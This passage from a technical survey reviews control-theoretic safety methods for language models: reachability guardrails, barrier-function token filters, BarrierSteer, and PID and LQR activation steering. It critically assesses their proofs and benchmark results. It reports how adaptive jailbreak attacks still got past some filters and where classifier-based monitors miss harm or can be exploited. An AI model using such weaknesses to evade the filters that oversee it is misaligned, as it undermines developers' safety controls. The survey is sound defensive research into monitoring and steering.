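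Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise three Llama models. For comparison, they built a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and trained it on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This monitor could only stop the agent. It had the lowest failure rate because each simulation ended when it raised an alarm, but it didn't increase the number of cars that reached the end. Adding recovery policies barely improved the result, even though one of them drove well by itself, because the alarms came too late for the car to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

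This is good evidence that a guardrail for agents should predict more than one step ahead, but reachability isn't the only way to do that. A classifier trained on whether each run eventually ended in a crash would also do so, and this comparison doesn't include one.

The second test is much smaller. An agent can remove at most five items from an online shopping cart before checkout, and the total has to be within $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without any special training. The model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. A difference of two carts could easily be due to chance. The task also needs little foresight, since removing the five most expensive items is always the best plan.

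In the third test, ReGuard gives advice in full sentences to a simulated driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B. ReGuard's prompt already contains the correct manoeuvre, so the test mainly measures persuasion. When ReGuard gave advice only if the driver's intended action looked dangerous, success rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, with interventions at 62% of steps. For a driver instructed to obey only urgent warnings, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, with interventions at 72% of steps. With this second driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its recommendation in capitals. This is helpful here, but training on outcomes alone would reward an exaggerated warning as much as an honest one.

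ReGuard's training depends on a simulator that plays out the consequences of actions and measures the margin from failure. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that reliable simulators are an open problem for many kinds of agent. Simulating a shopping cart is easy, but simulating whether an email will mislead its reader is much harder. ReGuard also has no formal guarantee, and each guardrail covers only the failure set it was trained on.

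### BRT-Align, a filter for text

The simulator is less of a problem when the system is the text itself, because researchers can run the language model to see what it will write. Karnik and Bansal (2025) do this in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. Their method, BRT-Align, named after the backward reachable tube, aims to detect that a reply will become offensive before it does, and to redirect it.

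BRT-Align uses the newest token's activation at layer 20 as the state z. It assumes greedy decoding, in which the language model always picks the most probable token, so the text develops without randomness. The failure set comes from an offensive-language classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, with ℓ = 0.5 − c, where c is the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive. A small network estimates V from z after every token. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, BRT-Align samples random changes to z up to a fixed size and applies the one with the highest estimated V.

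Karnik and Bansal trained two versions of the value network. One uses the discounted equation. The other learns directly from the classifier's verdict on the finished reply, which makes it an ordinary supervised classifier. They tested both on five language models, with prompts from three collections. The figures below are the shares of replies that the tweet classifier accepted as inoffensive:

| Language model | All prompts, no steering | All prompts, supervised version | All prompts, Bellman version | Prompts with offensive replies, supervised version | Prompts with offensive replies, Bellman version |
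|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.1% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 92.5% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 96.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

The last two columns cover only prompts that had led to an offensive reply without steering. On these, both versions usually did much better than SAP and RE-Control, two earlier methods that also treat a language model as a dynamical system, and they were faster. But part of the improvement probably comes from how the prompts were selected. If researchers pick out the worst replies, almost any change to the text will make many of them less offensive. On gpt-oss-20b, each of the earlier methods produced inoffensive replies to about 40% of these prompts while slightly lowering the share of inoffensive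 replies overall. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

The same classifier also defines failure during training and measures success afterwards, so the test can't detect harm that the classifier misses, such as politely worded instructions for a crime. The classifier misses a lot of harm. It accepted at least 85.9% of every model's unsteered replies on every collection, including one made up of 3,000 jailbreak prompts.

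Karnik and Bansal describe the steering as minimal because it acts only when V is low, but the changes it makes can be large. For Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon 7B, the maximum change is larger than the largest activation they measured at that layer. Steering also made the replies less coherent on most models. In one example, Llama 2 continued a prompt with a passage about sexual violence without steering, and with a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm" after steering.

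### Is it reachability or an early-warning classifier?

The car's value function assumes the best available action at every step. Karnik and Bansal define a value function of this kind for text, but the one they compute has no control inputs. It is the lowest value of ℓ over the rest of the reply that the model is going to write. The equivalent for the car would assume that the driver never brakes, so it would predict a crash at any speed and from any distance, even though most of those states are safe. A negative V in BRT-Align therefore means that the model will write something offensive if nobody intervenes, but steering may still prevent it.

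The state is also incomplete, because the newest token's activation leaves out the rest of the key-value cache, and ℓ depends on all the text so far. The network learns a statistical association between an activation and what tends to follow it.

Without choices or randomness, each prompt has only one future. Researchers can let the model finish its reply, score the text at every token and compute V exactly at each position. Predicting those values from activations is supervised learning that produces an early-warning classifier. The Bellman equation adds little except a different label, which is the worst score at any later point instead of the score at the end. The two labels should mostly agree, because the tweet classifier reads all the text so far and will usually still rate a reply that becomes offensive as offensive when it is finished.

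The detection results fit this explanation. On Llama 2 7B, the Bellman version caught 98.5% of the replies that turned offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. The supervised version caught 96.0% and passed 84.0%, for a better average. Neither is precise enough to halt generation automatically. About 10% of Llama 2's unsteered replies were offensive, so at these rates roughly 70% of the Bellman version's alarms would be false, compared with 60% for the supervised version. SAP and RE-Control were weak baselines in this test, because SAP flagged nearly everything and RE-Control almost nothing.

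The Bellman version raised its first correct alarm 3 to 17 tokens earlier, depending on the model, and steered Falcon 7B much more successfully. But a supervised classifier with a more sensitive threshold would also raise earlier alarms, along with more false ones, so a fair comparison would give both versions the same false-alarm rate.

To make BRT-Align a reachability method in the full sense, its designers would have to include the steering in the equation:

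V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over ε of V(f(z + ε))},

where ε is the change to the activation and f is the language model's step to the next token. They would also have to train V on replies that the steering had actually altered. At present, BRT-Align picks ε by consulting a network that has only seen unaltered activations, and its estimates may be wrong for the altered ones. ReGuard does learn from the consequences of its own actions, but in the driving test it had only three to choose from.

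## Barrier functions that filter generated text

A safety value function is expensive to compute because it takes every future action into account. With a *control barrier function*, a controller only has to check the next step. Engineers choose a function h of the state that is non-negative on a chosen safe region, and limit how fast it may fall. In discrete time, h qualifies if every state x in the region has at least one input u for which

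h(f(x, u)) ≥ γ·h(x).

Here f is the dynamics, and γ, between 0 and 1, is now the share of h that must remain after each step.

To prove that this keeps the system in the region, suppose h(x₀) ≥ 0 and the controller always picks an input that meets the condition. Then h(x₁) ≥ γ·h(x₀) ≥ 0, so x₁ is also in the region. The same argument applies at every later step, so after n steps h is at least γⁿ·h(x₀), which is never negative.

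For text, a step is one token. If h = 0.5 and the designer lets h fall by at most 20% per step, then γ is 0.8 and the next token must leave h at 0.4 or more. If it leaves exactly 0.4, the token after that must leave at least 0.32. If h keeps falling as fast as allowed, it is about 0.05 after ten tokens, so it can get close to zero but can't cross it.

The hard part is finding an h for which a suitable input always exists. For the car approaching a wall, the distance d is not a barrier function, because d can still be non-negative when a crash is already unavoidable. Subtracting the stopping distance gives h = d − v(v − 1)/2, which is a barrier function because braking leaves h unchanged. But an engineer has to know the stopping distance to write this h down. The one-step check takes little computation because the engineer already looked ahead when designing h.

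A filter based on h leaves a proposed input unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise makes the smallest change needed to meet it. With γ = 0, the filter acts only when the next state would be outside the region, and a higher γ makes it act earlier. At 5 metres and 2 m/s, h is 4, and coasting for a second would reduce it to 2. With γ = 0.8, h must still be at least 3.2 after that second, so the filter brakes at once. With γ = 0, it brakes as late as the least-restrictive filter did.

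Such a filter suits engineers because they can add it to a finished system without changing that system, and it leaves acceptable inputs alone. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes placing the filter between a language model and a machine, where it adjusts the model's commands before the machine carries them out. The designs below apply the same idea to the text itself.

### Checking each token before the draw

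*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the input. A classifier scores the text as positive, neutral and negative, and the barrier function h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so h is non-negative when the classifier rates the text as positive. The filter goes through the candidate tokens from most to least probable, appends each one to the text, and keeps it if the new h is at least γ times the old one. It stops when it has 30 acceptable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The program then draws the next token from them.

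Rescaling gives the rejected tokens zero probability while changing the original distribution as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. If the acceptable tokens originally had 60% of the probability, the divergence is log(1/0.6), or about 0.51 nats.

*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) reports the largest test. They gave Llama 3 8B the first five tokens of each of 50 Reddit posts and generated up to 30 more. They chose openings that the classifier rated as positive but that the unfiltered model had continued non-positively, which probably makes the unfiltered results look worse than they would on ordinary text. Another language model scored the results for naturalness and positiveness.

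| Filter | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The row for γ = 0 is the most informative, because that filter is an ordinary blocklist. It rejects a token only if the classifier would stop rating the text as positive, which needs no control theory. (The name "blocklist" is correctly given to γ = 0 in the 2024 paper but to γ = 1 in the 2025 paper, apparently by mistake.) The settings from 0.2 to 0.8 gave nearly the same positiveness as the blocklist, and the small differences follow no clear pattern. At γ = 1, h can never fall, and positiveness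 rose sharply, but one text turned into hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter". The experiment, which measured positiveness rather than harm, therefore shows that filtering by a classifier works but gives little sign that the barrier condition improves on it.

Checking single tokens can also reject acceptable text too early. In Miyaoka and Inoue's example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", a filter might reject the beginning before the text gets to the compliment. The classifier was also trained on complete texts and may misjudge fragments. Their second version therefore generates three tokens at a time, discards chunks that fail the condition, and samples again until it has K acceptable chunks.

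They compared this version with blockwise best-of-K, a simpler method that generates K chunks and keeps the one with the highest score. With K = 2, 30% of the best-of-K texts were not positive, compared with none of the filtered ones. With K = 5, all the texts from both methods were positive. The filter's texts also scored higher for naturalness (0.722 against 0.592 for K = 2, and 0.727 against 0.701 for K = 5). But this version of the filter draws again until a sample passes, which is rejection sampling, so the comparison is between two simple sampling methods. The filter took about half as long per token. It has to generate at least as many chunks, so the difference in time presumably comes from the code.

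In *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka from the same group later reported that the filter also kept Llama 3 8B on a chosen topic, even when they introduced distractions.

### Steering only the first token

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, intervene inside the model, before it computes any probabilities. They treat depth through the layers as continuous time, and the state is the set of all token vectors at the current depth. They add one token before the prompt and assume that a controller can move that token's vector freely from layer to layer. The barrier is a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's score for the last token's vector, which determines the next word.

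The first token affects the last one only through attention, so the input can't change the rate of h immediately. It changes the rate of the rate, as a car's engine changes its speed and only then its position. The filter therefore needs a second-order condition. Let h₁ = dh/dt + a·h, with a > 0, and require dh₁/dt ≥ −b·h₁, with b > 0. Substituting gives

d²h/dt² + (a + b)·dh/dt + a·b·h ≥ 0.

If h₁ starts non-negative, it stays so, which means that h never falls faster than at the rate a·h and therefore stays non-negative too.

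Silvestre and colleagues prove that a suitable input exists for almost every choice of the model's attention weights, provided that the classifier is smooth and its score has a non-zero slope wherever the text is at or beyond the edge of the safe region. They show that the first token can move the last one in any direction unless a certain determinant is zero. That determinant is a smooth function of the weights and isn't zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues present this as the key result in their survey.

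The phrase "almost every" is weaker than it sounds because the proof covers one state at a time. For any given number x, almost every w makes x − w non-zero, but for every w there is an x that makes the difference zero. Similarly, a particular trained model may have states in which the first token can't push the last one in the required direction. The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the push. Silvestre and colleagues don't design a controller or run experiments, so they have no results for harm, fluency or speed.

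### BarrierSteer

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested barriers on real models and attacks. The state is the newest token's activation z at layer 20, and the input is a change to that activation. Four small neural networks, with about 24 million weights in total for the smallest model, act as the barriers b₁ to b₄. Their training labels come from a separate classifier with 13 billion parameters, which labels each of the model's replies as safe or unsafe. Every token gets its reply's label, so the networks learn to recognise the early tokens of a reply that turns out to be unsafe, much as BRT-Align does.

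A formula combines the barriers into one:

B = −(1/κ)·log(sum over k of exp(−κ·bₖ)).

For large κ, B is just below the lowest of the barriers. If u₀ is the change in z since the previous token, BarrierSteer replaces it with the nearest u that satisfies

∇B·u + α·B ≥ 0.

This has an explicit solution. If u₀ falls short by s, the method adds s·∇B/|∇B|². This makes BarrierSteer much faster than SAP, the earlier method, whose safety boundary has flat faces and which searches for each correction by gradient descent. On Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds per correction, compared with 191 for SAP, and generating a whole set of replies took 12% longer than with no filter.

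The main test used 80 harmful behaviours that were not in the training data. The first three columns of results show how often nine standard attacks succeeded. An adaptive attack adjusts its prompts to get past the defence.

| Model | Attacks, no filter | Attacks, SAP | Attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer | Maths score, no filter | Maths score, BarrierSteer |
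|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% | 64.2% | 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% | 24.9% | 13.0% |

These are strong results against the standard attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. The side effects were usually small. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most four percentage points, general knowledge hardly changed, and Gemma's score on a test of conversational quality fell from 7.19 to 7.15 out of 10. However, Qwen2's maths score fell by half.

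The strength α also matters more than the table shows. Tran and colleagues report using α = 0.01 for these results, but the figures for the first three models match those they list elsewhere for α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time on Ministral and 73% on Gemma, slightly more often than with no filter. On Qwen2, raising α to 1 nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts.

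In another test, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. Without a filter, 22.8% of Qwen2's replies were harmful. A single barrier cut this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together cut it to 0.9%. The combined version used κ = 0.01, which with 14 barriers of ordinary size makes B roughly their average minus 264. Whenever the filter acts, it therefore treats the activation as very far outside the safe region and applies an extremely large correction. Tran and colleagues report only the rate of harmful replies for this test, so some of the improvement could come from replies that no longer make sense.

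It is also unclear how much the barrier condition contributes. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers only to decide when to apply a fixed correction to Gemma, attacks still succeeded at least 12.5% of the time, so choosing the direction separately for each token clearly helps. But they didn't try a plain gradient step of fixed size on the same networks, which would have shown whether the barrier formula matters.

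### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A barrier function lets the state come as close to the boundary as it likes, so a small error could push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, extend Silvestre and colleagues' design to keep h above a margin ε. The state, the input and the toxicity score are the same, but the filter now uses a *barrier Lyapunov function*,

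V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)),

which becomes infinite as h falls to ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 1.10 at h = 0.15 and 2.40 at h = 0.11. The filter requires V to fall whenever h is below a target level, here 0.3. They prove that h then never drops below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. The proof requires the same control over the last token as before, and a prompt that starts close to the margin must already be moving away from it.

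Singh and colleagues tested their filter in a simulation with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and a single attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the boundary was h = 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. The average control effort was 24.2, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary filter. Even without disturbances, 1.3% of the runs breached the margin that the theorem protects. The researchers suspect that this is because the theorem assumes a controller that acts continuously, while the simulated one acted at intervals. With an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1, 18% of runs crossed the boundary itself, compared with 55% for the ordinary filter. The researchers make no claims about deployed language models, and they did not measure harm or fluency.

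### A proof about a classifier

Of these designs, Miyaoka and Inoue's token filter has the proof that best matches the running system. The filter can determine exactly what text each token would produce, so it needs no model of the dynamics. Random sampling doesn't invalidate the proof, because the filter removes unacceptable tokens before the draw. When a controller can't determine the outcome in advance, the condition has to account for the risk in some other way. For example, *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (2022) applies the condition to a measure of the risk in the next value of h and uses much the same induction.

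But the token filter's proof assumes that an acceptable token exists, and nobody has shown that one always does. The program keeps searching until it has found 30 acceptable tokens. At γ = 1, it rejected about 350 candidates per generated token, and the tokens it accepted were often ones to which the model gave very low probability. A classifier score rates the text so far, so it resembles the car's distance from the wall more than its stopping distance. A sentence may be acceptable so far but have no natural ending that is also acceptable.

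A simple way to fill this gap is for the filter to always allow the model to end its reply. Stopping leaves the text, and presumably its score, unchanged, so the filter would always have an acceptable option, just as the car can always brake. However, some replies would break off mid-sentence.

The proof also assumes that the text starts in the safe region, as all of Miyaoka and Inoue's openings did. If a hostile prompt starts the text at h = −0.5 and γ is 0.8, the next token only has to bring h up to −0.4 and the one after that to −0.32, and the required minimum keeps rising toward zero without reaching it.

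BarrierSteer's theorem matches its system less closely. The proof assumes that only the filter changes the activation, but the language model computes a new activation for every token, from that token and the cache. The filter also does nothing until a barrier is already negative, so it doesn't enforce the condition inside the safe region, where the invariance proof needs it. The remaining guarantee is only that a correction makes progress towards the region, and that progress can be very small. If B is −1 and hasn't changed since the previous token, a correction with α = 0.01 raises it to only about −0.99. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected activation may still be outside the region.

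Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that h stays non-negative. An earlier abstract for *BarrierSteer* called for "rigorous theoretical guarantees", but Tran and colleagues now say that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended property. They give two reasons why the barriers won't capture it perfectly: the training data cover only a tiny part of what a model could write, and later layers can still turn an activation that looks safe into unsafe text. In the car example, keeping h non-negative prevents a crash because h is a formula for the stopping distance. A text filter instead uses a network's estimate of harm as h, so if the estimate is wrong, the text can be harmful even though the theorem holds.

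Filtering can make such errors matter more, because it searches for outputs that the classifier accepts. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful continuations, a filter that works through 350 harmful candidates will pass three or four of them. The hashtags at γ = 1 are a harmless example of the same effect.

As with BRT-Align, BarrierSteer's evaluation can't detect errors of this kind, because it relies on the classifier that labelled the training data. By that measure, a system that discarded every reply the classifier flagged would score perfectly. Tran and colleagues compared their method with safety reminders, fine-tuning and other kinds of steering, but not with discarding flagged replies and resampling. BarrierSteer's advantage over resampling would be speed, since its barriers are hundreds of times smaller than the classifier and can act before a reply is finished.

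Some competing methods don't use barrier functions. *CARE* (2025) uses a guard model to detect unsafe text, then returns to an earlier point and has the language model criticise its own answer before continuing. It reports few harmful replies and little loss of quality. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses the theory of constrained decision problems to steer the choice of tokens, and offers a safety guarantee that holds with probability one.

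Karnik and Bansal object that earlier control-based filters either react too late or use too limited a description of the state. *RBCBF* addresses the late reaction by combining rollback with barrier corrections. It estimates how risk has built up over the text, returns to the token where the trouble began, and applies the corrections from there. The paper reports that this method produces fewer harmful replies than earlier rollback methods, and that the model returns to the same harmful content less often after a correction.

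## Steering a model's activations with PID and optimal controllers

BarrierSteer changes an activation only after one of its barriers turns negative, whereas ordinary activation steering adds the same vector to the activations at every token, whatever the model is writing. Some researchers now treat that vector as a controller's output and the model's layers as time steps, and ask whether better controllers would steer the model more reliably.

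### How researchers make a steering vector

To steer a model away from toxic text, researchers collect toxic and harmless prompts, run the model on them and record its activations at every layer. The steering vector r(k) for layer k is the average activation on the harmless prompts minus the average on the toxic ones.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for harmless prompts and (1, 5) for toxic ones. Subtracting the toxic average from the harmless one gives r = (3, −4). The simplest method, Activation Addition, adds α·r to the activation, where α sets the strength of the push. With α = 0.5, it turns (2, 4) into (3.5, 2). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, −0.8). The projection v·x, called the *feature strength*, measures how far an activation x lies in the harmless direction. Here the push raises it from −2 to 0.5.

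This assumes that a model represents a feature such as toxicity as a direction in its activations, which often seems to be roughly true. But r includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts. If the toxic prompts were also shorter, steering might change the length of the answers too.

A push at one layer also changes the activations at all later layers. Mean-AcT can account for this by computing the vectors one layer at a time, applying the pushes for earlier layers before measuring the difference at the next one.

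### The error that proportional steering leaves

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, point out that r(k) is an average error, the gap between where the activations are and where they should be. Adding a multiple of it is therefore a form of proportional control. In their linear approximation, the average error e(k) follows

e(k+1) = A(k)·(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k),

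where u(k) is the push and A(k) is the average effect of layer k on small changes. The disturbance w(k) arises partly because a layer affects different prompts differently.

A simplified version with one number shows the problem. Suppose each layer passes on 90% of the error and adds 0.2, and the controller subtracts half of the present error:

e → 0.9e − 0.5e + 0.2.

The error settles at one third, where e = 0.4e + 0.2. Without steering, it would settle at 2. As with the car on the hill, proportional control reduces the error but can't bring it to zero. A stronger push leaves a smaller error, but if the push is more than 1.9 times the error, the error alternates between positive and negative and keeps growing in size.

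Nguyen and colleagues therefore use all three terms of a PID controller, much as Stooke and colleagues did for training penalties:

u(k) = K_P·r(k) + K_I·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_D·[r(k) − r(k−1)].

If K_I is 0.3 in the example, the error can settle only at zero, where the accumulated term cancels the disturbance of 0.2. But an error that starts at 2 goes to 1, 0, −0.7 and −0.98 before it turns back, the same kind of overshoot that integral control caused in training penalties. Adding a derivative term with K_D = 0.3 weakens the push while the error is falling and limits the overshoot to −0.86.

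A smaller integral gain works better here. With K_I = 0.1 and no derivative term, the overshoot is only −0.21, and adding a derivative term with K_D = 0.2 makes it slightly worse, at −0.24. Nguyen and colleagues give a proof that the derivative term never enlarges the first overshoot. But the proof assumes the two controllers have reached the same error and the same accumulated sum, and in practice they would have diverged by then.

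The proof that the integral term is stable also has a gap. For the one-number example, the stability condition is correct and allows any K_I between 0 and 0.6. For real layers, the argument has a sign error. With the sign corrected, the bound on the error grows from layer to layer for any positive K_I, so it doesn't establish stability. The stability proof for the full PID controller relies on this result, so it has the same gap, though the controller may still be stable.

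The predicted pattern appeared in both a 150-layer model with random weights and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Proportional steering alone left a lasting error. Adding an integral term removed the error but caused overshoot, which a derivative term reduced.

In the main test on toxicity, Nguyen and colleagues gave two models 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text openings. A classifier flagged 4.17% of Gemma-2-2B's unsteered continuations as toxic, compared with 0.68% for Mean-AcT computed in order and 0.51% with the PID terms added. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. The gain over Mean-AcT on Gemma is smaller than the variation between runs. A language model acting as judge rated 2.90% of Gemma's PID-steered continuations as toxic, far more than the classifier did. Steering slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge,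 from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama. The method also changed the style of pictures from an image generator.

### A controller that doesn't measure

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that PID steering computes its control signals offline and is therefore in effect open-loop. The formula supports this objection because every r(k) is an average over training prompts. Once researchers have computed the pushes, the model gets the same ones for every prompt, with no adjustment for its activations on that prompt.

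In the example, suppose one prompt's error starts 1 above the average. Fixed pushes don't respond to this excess, so it shrinks by only 10% per layer and is still 0.35 after ten layers. A proportional controller that measured this prompt's own error would shrink the excess by 60% per layer, leaving about 0.0001 after ten layers.

Nguyen and colleagues call their design closed-loop, which is true in the limited sense that, when they compute the vectors in order, each one depends on how earlier pushes affected the average training prompt. Activation Addition doesn't make even this adjustment, so it is only loosely a proportional controller. In the example, the error settles at 2 without steering, but a fixed push of 1 at every layer would drive it towards −8, because the push doesn't shrink as the error does.

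### A push only when it is needed

An earlier method, *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024), already measured the activation before acting. Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering, which nudges a model towards an outcome, from control, which keeps a quantity within stated limits. Their method trains a *linear probe* for each layer. The probe computes a weighted sum w·x of the activation x and converts it into an estimate of a property of the text, such as the probability that it is toxic. The user chooses an allowed range for the estimate.

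If the estimate is within the range, the method does nothing. Otherwise it adds the smallest vector that brings the estimate to the edge of the range. For an upper limit c on the weighted sum, that vector is

θ = −(w·x − c)·w/|w|².

If w = (−0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 4), the weighted sum is 2, which the sigmoid function turns into an 88% probability of toxicity. A limit of 50% means c = 0, so the correction is θ = (1.2, −1.6) and the new activation is (3.2, 2.4), whose weighted sum is 0. BarrierSteer's correction has the same form, but its boundary is curved.

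The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the probe's estimate at the layers where the method acts. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that guaranteeing a property of the text needs "rigid assumptions", including that the probe correctly maps activations to the property. They report that the method worked for toxicity, sentiment and switching between English and Spanish, while maintaining the quality of the text. The calculation adds little to the running time.

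Skifstad and colleagues add that the method treats each layer separately. It finds the smallest push for the current layer, but a slightly different push might have more effect after passing through the next ten layers.

### Planning the pushes backwards

Skifstad and colleagues' own method, Activation-LQR, plans across layers. It uses the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which finds the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared pushes in a linear system. For an error that follows e(k+1) = A·e(k) − u(k), with weight Q on errors and R on pushes, let S(k)·e² be the lowest cost still to come from layer k. The best push is u(k) = K(k)·e(k), where

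K(k) = A·S(k+1)/(S(k+1) + R) and

S(k) = Q + A²·R·S(k+1)/(S(k+1) + R).

This is the *Riccati recursion*. It starts from the last layer, where S is a chosen weight on the final error, and works backwards. With A = 0.9 and every weight equal to 1, the last push removes 0.45 of the error, the one before it 0.53, and earlier ones about 0.54. Earlier pushes are slightly stronger because they also reduce the errors at later layers.

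In a real model, A(k) is the layer's *Jacobian*, a matrix that describes how a small change to the activation entering the layer changes the activation leaving it. The Riccati recursion then gives a matrix K(k) for each layer. While the model runs, the controller measures the feature strength of the newest token's activation z(k) and adds

u(k) = (β(k) − v(k)·z(k))·K(k)v(k),

where the target β(k) is λ times the length of r(k), and the user sets λ. If λ is 0.5 in the two-number example, the target is 2.5. The activation (2, 4) has strength −2, so the error is 4.5. An activation with strength 2.5 gets no push, and a stronger one gets a push in the toxic direction. The controller therefore holds a level of harmlessness, whereas Cheng and Amo Alonso's method can enforce a minimum.

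This is real feedback, but it is proportional. With the regulator's gain of about 0.54, the earlier example with a constant disturbance settles at 0.31, only slightly better than one third. Nguyen and colleagues' objection to proportional steering therefore applies to Activation-LQR too.

### Are the layers linear enough?

Computing Jacobians for every new token would be far too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, along the average path of the desired prompts, and reuse the resulting K(k). This works only if a layer has similar Jacobians for different prompts, because the same linear approximation has to serve many different activations. Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee this, since it only makes a function nearly linear over a small enough distance.

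To check, Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the directions each amplifies most, using a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect match). For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle. Prompts about a single topic scored around 0.5 in the middle layers. Results were similar in three other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they mixed code with Japanese or with adversarial prompts, the Jacobians matched better within each kind of prompt than between kinds, but some similarity between kinds remained.

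This is decent evidence of shared structure, but a score of 0.5 still allows for large errors. Cheng and Amo Alonso cite evidence that steering works best in the middle layers, where the approximation seems weakest.

Skifstad and colleagues also bound the tracking error δ(k), which is the deviation from the average path at layer k. The bound is the sum of three contributions: the initial deviation, the mismatch between the average path and a path the model could follow, and a curvature error of at most L·|δ|²/2 per layer. The controlled layers shrink or enlarge each contribution as it passes through them. For example, if every layer halved the deviation and then added at most 0.1, the bound would approach 0.2 over many layers.

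In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual error stayed below the calculated bound at every layer. But the true L is unknown, so the calculation used the largest sampled value, which a new prompt could exceed. With adversarial or foreign-language prompts, the bound became looser, although the measured tracking remained stable.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem describes a different controller. It assumes a push of −K(k)δ(k), which responds to every deviation from the average path. Activation-LQR, the method people would use, responds only to the component of the deviation along v(k) and leaves deviations in all other directions uncorrected. The shrinkage the theorem relies on may therefore not occur with Activation-LQR.

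### Toxicity, truthfulness and cost

Skifstad and colleagues tested toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, with five runs of 1,000 prompts per model. They also built a PID controller that uses the measured feature strength, which they call Setpoint-PID. These are the percentages of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic:

| Model | No steering | Mean-AcT | PID steering | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
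|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 | 0.18 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.64 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | Not tested | Not tested | 2.32 | 1.12 |

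Some of the lowest figures come from damaged text. Researchers detect this damage with *perplexity*, which rises when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. On Llama-3.2-1B, Setpoint-PID raised perplexity from 9 to 192, and Mean-AcT raised it to 32. Activation-LQR usually raised perplexity less, but on Qwen-2.5-3B it raised it from 9 to 22. On Gemma-2-2B its perplexity was 12.3, the highest of the eight steering methods tested.

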